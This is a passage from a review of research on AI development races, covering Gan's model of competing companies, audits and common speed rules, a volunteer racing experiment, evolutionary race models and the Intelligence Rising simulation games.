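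Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would move both countries towards a pause. Their evidence consists mostly of statements by experts, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. It shows little about what leaders in Beijing or Washington would risk. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The logic of the four cases doesn't depend on that, but the claim that a moratorium may be closer than people assume deserves more caution.

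### Three companies and a common rule

A country can lead its rivals while its own companies race each other. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three equal companies going through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research. A company that arrives early is more likely to win a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all.

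Delay has value in this model because safety researchers keep learning. Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total danger. A racing company accepts that month only if

*V* ≥ *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves a company's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, that is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month.

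If one rule set the pace for all three companies, none would lose the prize by delaying a month. Each would also take into account all of the danger their speed creates, instead of only a third of it. The threshold would fall to *r*, which is 0.25%, so they would accept far more delay.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
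| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The difference between 18 and 69 months is large, but the rule that produces the 69-month figure would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute, which is close to a ban. A rule that delayed the finish by no more than a year would still leave a 47% risk.

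Gan's companies all start level, so the paper doesn't say how a lead would affect them. Its payoff formula does give a rough answer. For a company whose chance of the prize is *p*, the prize makes finishing a month sooner worth

*κ* × 3*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 + 3*p*).

For three evenly matched companies, the gain from speed is 2.5% a month. A company three months ahead of two evenly matched rivals would gain only about 1% less than that. With a 12-month lead the gain would still be 2.1%, and it would take a lead of about 28 months to bring it down to 1.1%. A lead that large would make a company noticeably less hurried, but American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the formula is roughly right, today's leads over domestic rivals do very little to make companies more careful.

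One company's restraint also achieves little. If one of the three cut its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, because each would then have only one serious rival. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. The company that held back would also want to speed up again as soon as it could, so a voluntary pledge wouldn't last. Anthropic's six-week delay is a much smaller step than such a cut, and Gan's result suggests it will reduce the danger mainly through what the company learns about safety in that time.

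In Gan's model, complete openness would slow the companies as much as a common rule would. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. But foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would get the findings too, so a country that cared about its lead over China could hardly accept this remedy.

### Audits without a speed limit

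Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, whose audits do not limit how fast companies develop AI. In the model, an audit changes neither the prize nor the companies' odds of winning it, so each company gains as much from speed as before and the race continues at the same pace.

Audits might still make companies do more safety research. If every company had to devote 25% of its compute to safety research instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It wouldn't fall further because the companies would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. Under a common rule on speed, the same amount of safety research would lower the risk to 4.1%.

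The companies also offset part of the benefit if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement in productivity would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same pace. But safer development makes speed less dangerous, so they move faster and the risk falls only to 66%.

This probably overstates how far real companies would offset safety work. A company that spends 25% of its compute on safety and 75% on capability has none left to serve customers. Companies in the model lose no income by doing this, because they earn nothing from customers until the takeoff period ends, but OpenAI or Anthropic would soon run out of money.

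Gan also treats audits as unable to hold back an AI model. If the board committee that the Accord calls for delayed a model for three months until engineers had fixed a problem, the audit would in effect impose a speed limit. Gan acknowledges that the analysis doesn't measure how well monitoring and oversight work. The result is best read as a warning about audits that companies can pass without slowing down, which the Accord doesn't rule out.

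### How much depends on the assumed numbers

Several of Gan's most quotable figures are inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. Gan then chose *κ* so that racing companies would spend 50% of their compute on capability research. Gan therefore assumes that competition leads to an 18-month takeoff and uses the model to calculate how much slower takeoff would be under a common rule.

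In a milder case, with a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would still lower the risk, to 3.8%, but the gain shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The commercial prize also becomes a less clear explanation for the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the prize closes 91% of that gap in the main case and 69% in the milder one. If the companies first learn to account for all the danger they create, removing the prize closes only 39% and 20%, respectively.

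Companies do not choose to spend half their compute on capability research at any value of *κ* if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12%. If the takeoff would last 36 months, the common rule extends it to 84 months and leaves a 4% risk.

The result depends most on whether safety researchers learn anything during a delay. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule. Gan assumes that a year of ordinary safety research removes nearly two-thirds of the remaining danger at any given level of capability. Anyone who doubts that assumption has good reason to doubt the 69-month figure too.

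### Volunteers in a staged race

Formal models assume that developers calculate, whereas *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports what people did. Volunteers recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had moved furthest won a prize worth £2.

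Unsafe choices could cause the winner to lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose safety more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk would predict unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. The 338 players in the main analysis made the unsafe choice about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The share was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

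The rules may partly explain why a higher maximum made so little difference, because players in either group could win at little risk against a rival who always played safe. One unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize, and it carried a 6.7% risk of losing everything if the maximum was 60%, or a 10% risk if the maximum was 90%.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy a rival's unsafe choices. In one of the main regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

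The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, players who were further ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this association was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). Players who had just made an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to repeat it the further ahead they were. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations don't establish that one round's choice caused the next.

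The finding about copying is the more useful one for people who study real laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues also expect teams to lower safety in response to each other, and the finding suggests that a leader's conduct could influence a follower as much as the size of the lead does. But the players were volunteers playing for £2, with no board, regulator or reputation to consider. The setback in the game also harmed only the winner who had taken the risk, while a loss of control could harm everyone. That might make real developers more careful than the players, or less careful if most of the harm would fall on others.

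The game belongs to a family of models in which developers gradually imitate whoever is doing better. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses one to study when society needs regulation. In a race where the prize is close and ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, careless development spreads when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, even though everyone would be better off with safety. Above 78%, developers become careful without regulation.

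These figures apply when every developer competes equally with every other. In simulations where a few developers had many more connections than the rest, unsafe behaviour was much less common. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators might influence a whole industry through a few central companies. The idea is attractive for frontier AI, which has only a few leading companies, but the simulations used populations of at least 100 developers.

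### Simulation games

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and technology companies competing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

In the games, companies usually ended up racing each other. Company teams stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Blocs formed along national lines, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Governments usually had to impose cooperation, and even then deception was common. The facilitators list the theft of model weights or algorithms among the most common events across all the games.

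Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so the games are better evidence about close races than about what a country with a secure lead would do. They support Katzke and Futerman's concern, derived from theory, that a country about to lose might attack. They give little evidence that players with a small lead used it to work on safety.

The games can't show how often any of this would happen in reality. Three facilitators helped to design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions, and then wrote up their own recollections. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked on AI or were training to, and people who have read about AI races may act out the race they expect. Players also faced no real consequences for decisions such as ordering a missile strike.

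Over the four years, the facilitators became more willing to accept a future in which China "wins", especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to see such guarantees, for both democratic and non-democratic governments, as critical to a good outcome. In Armstrong's terms, a guarantee would lower *e*, because a country that expected to keep governing itself would have less to fear from coming second. The facilitators are three people giving their judgment after almost 200 hours of play, and they add that too little research has been done on how governments could write such an agreement.
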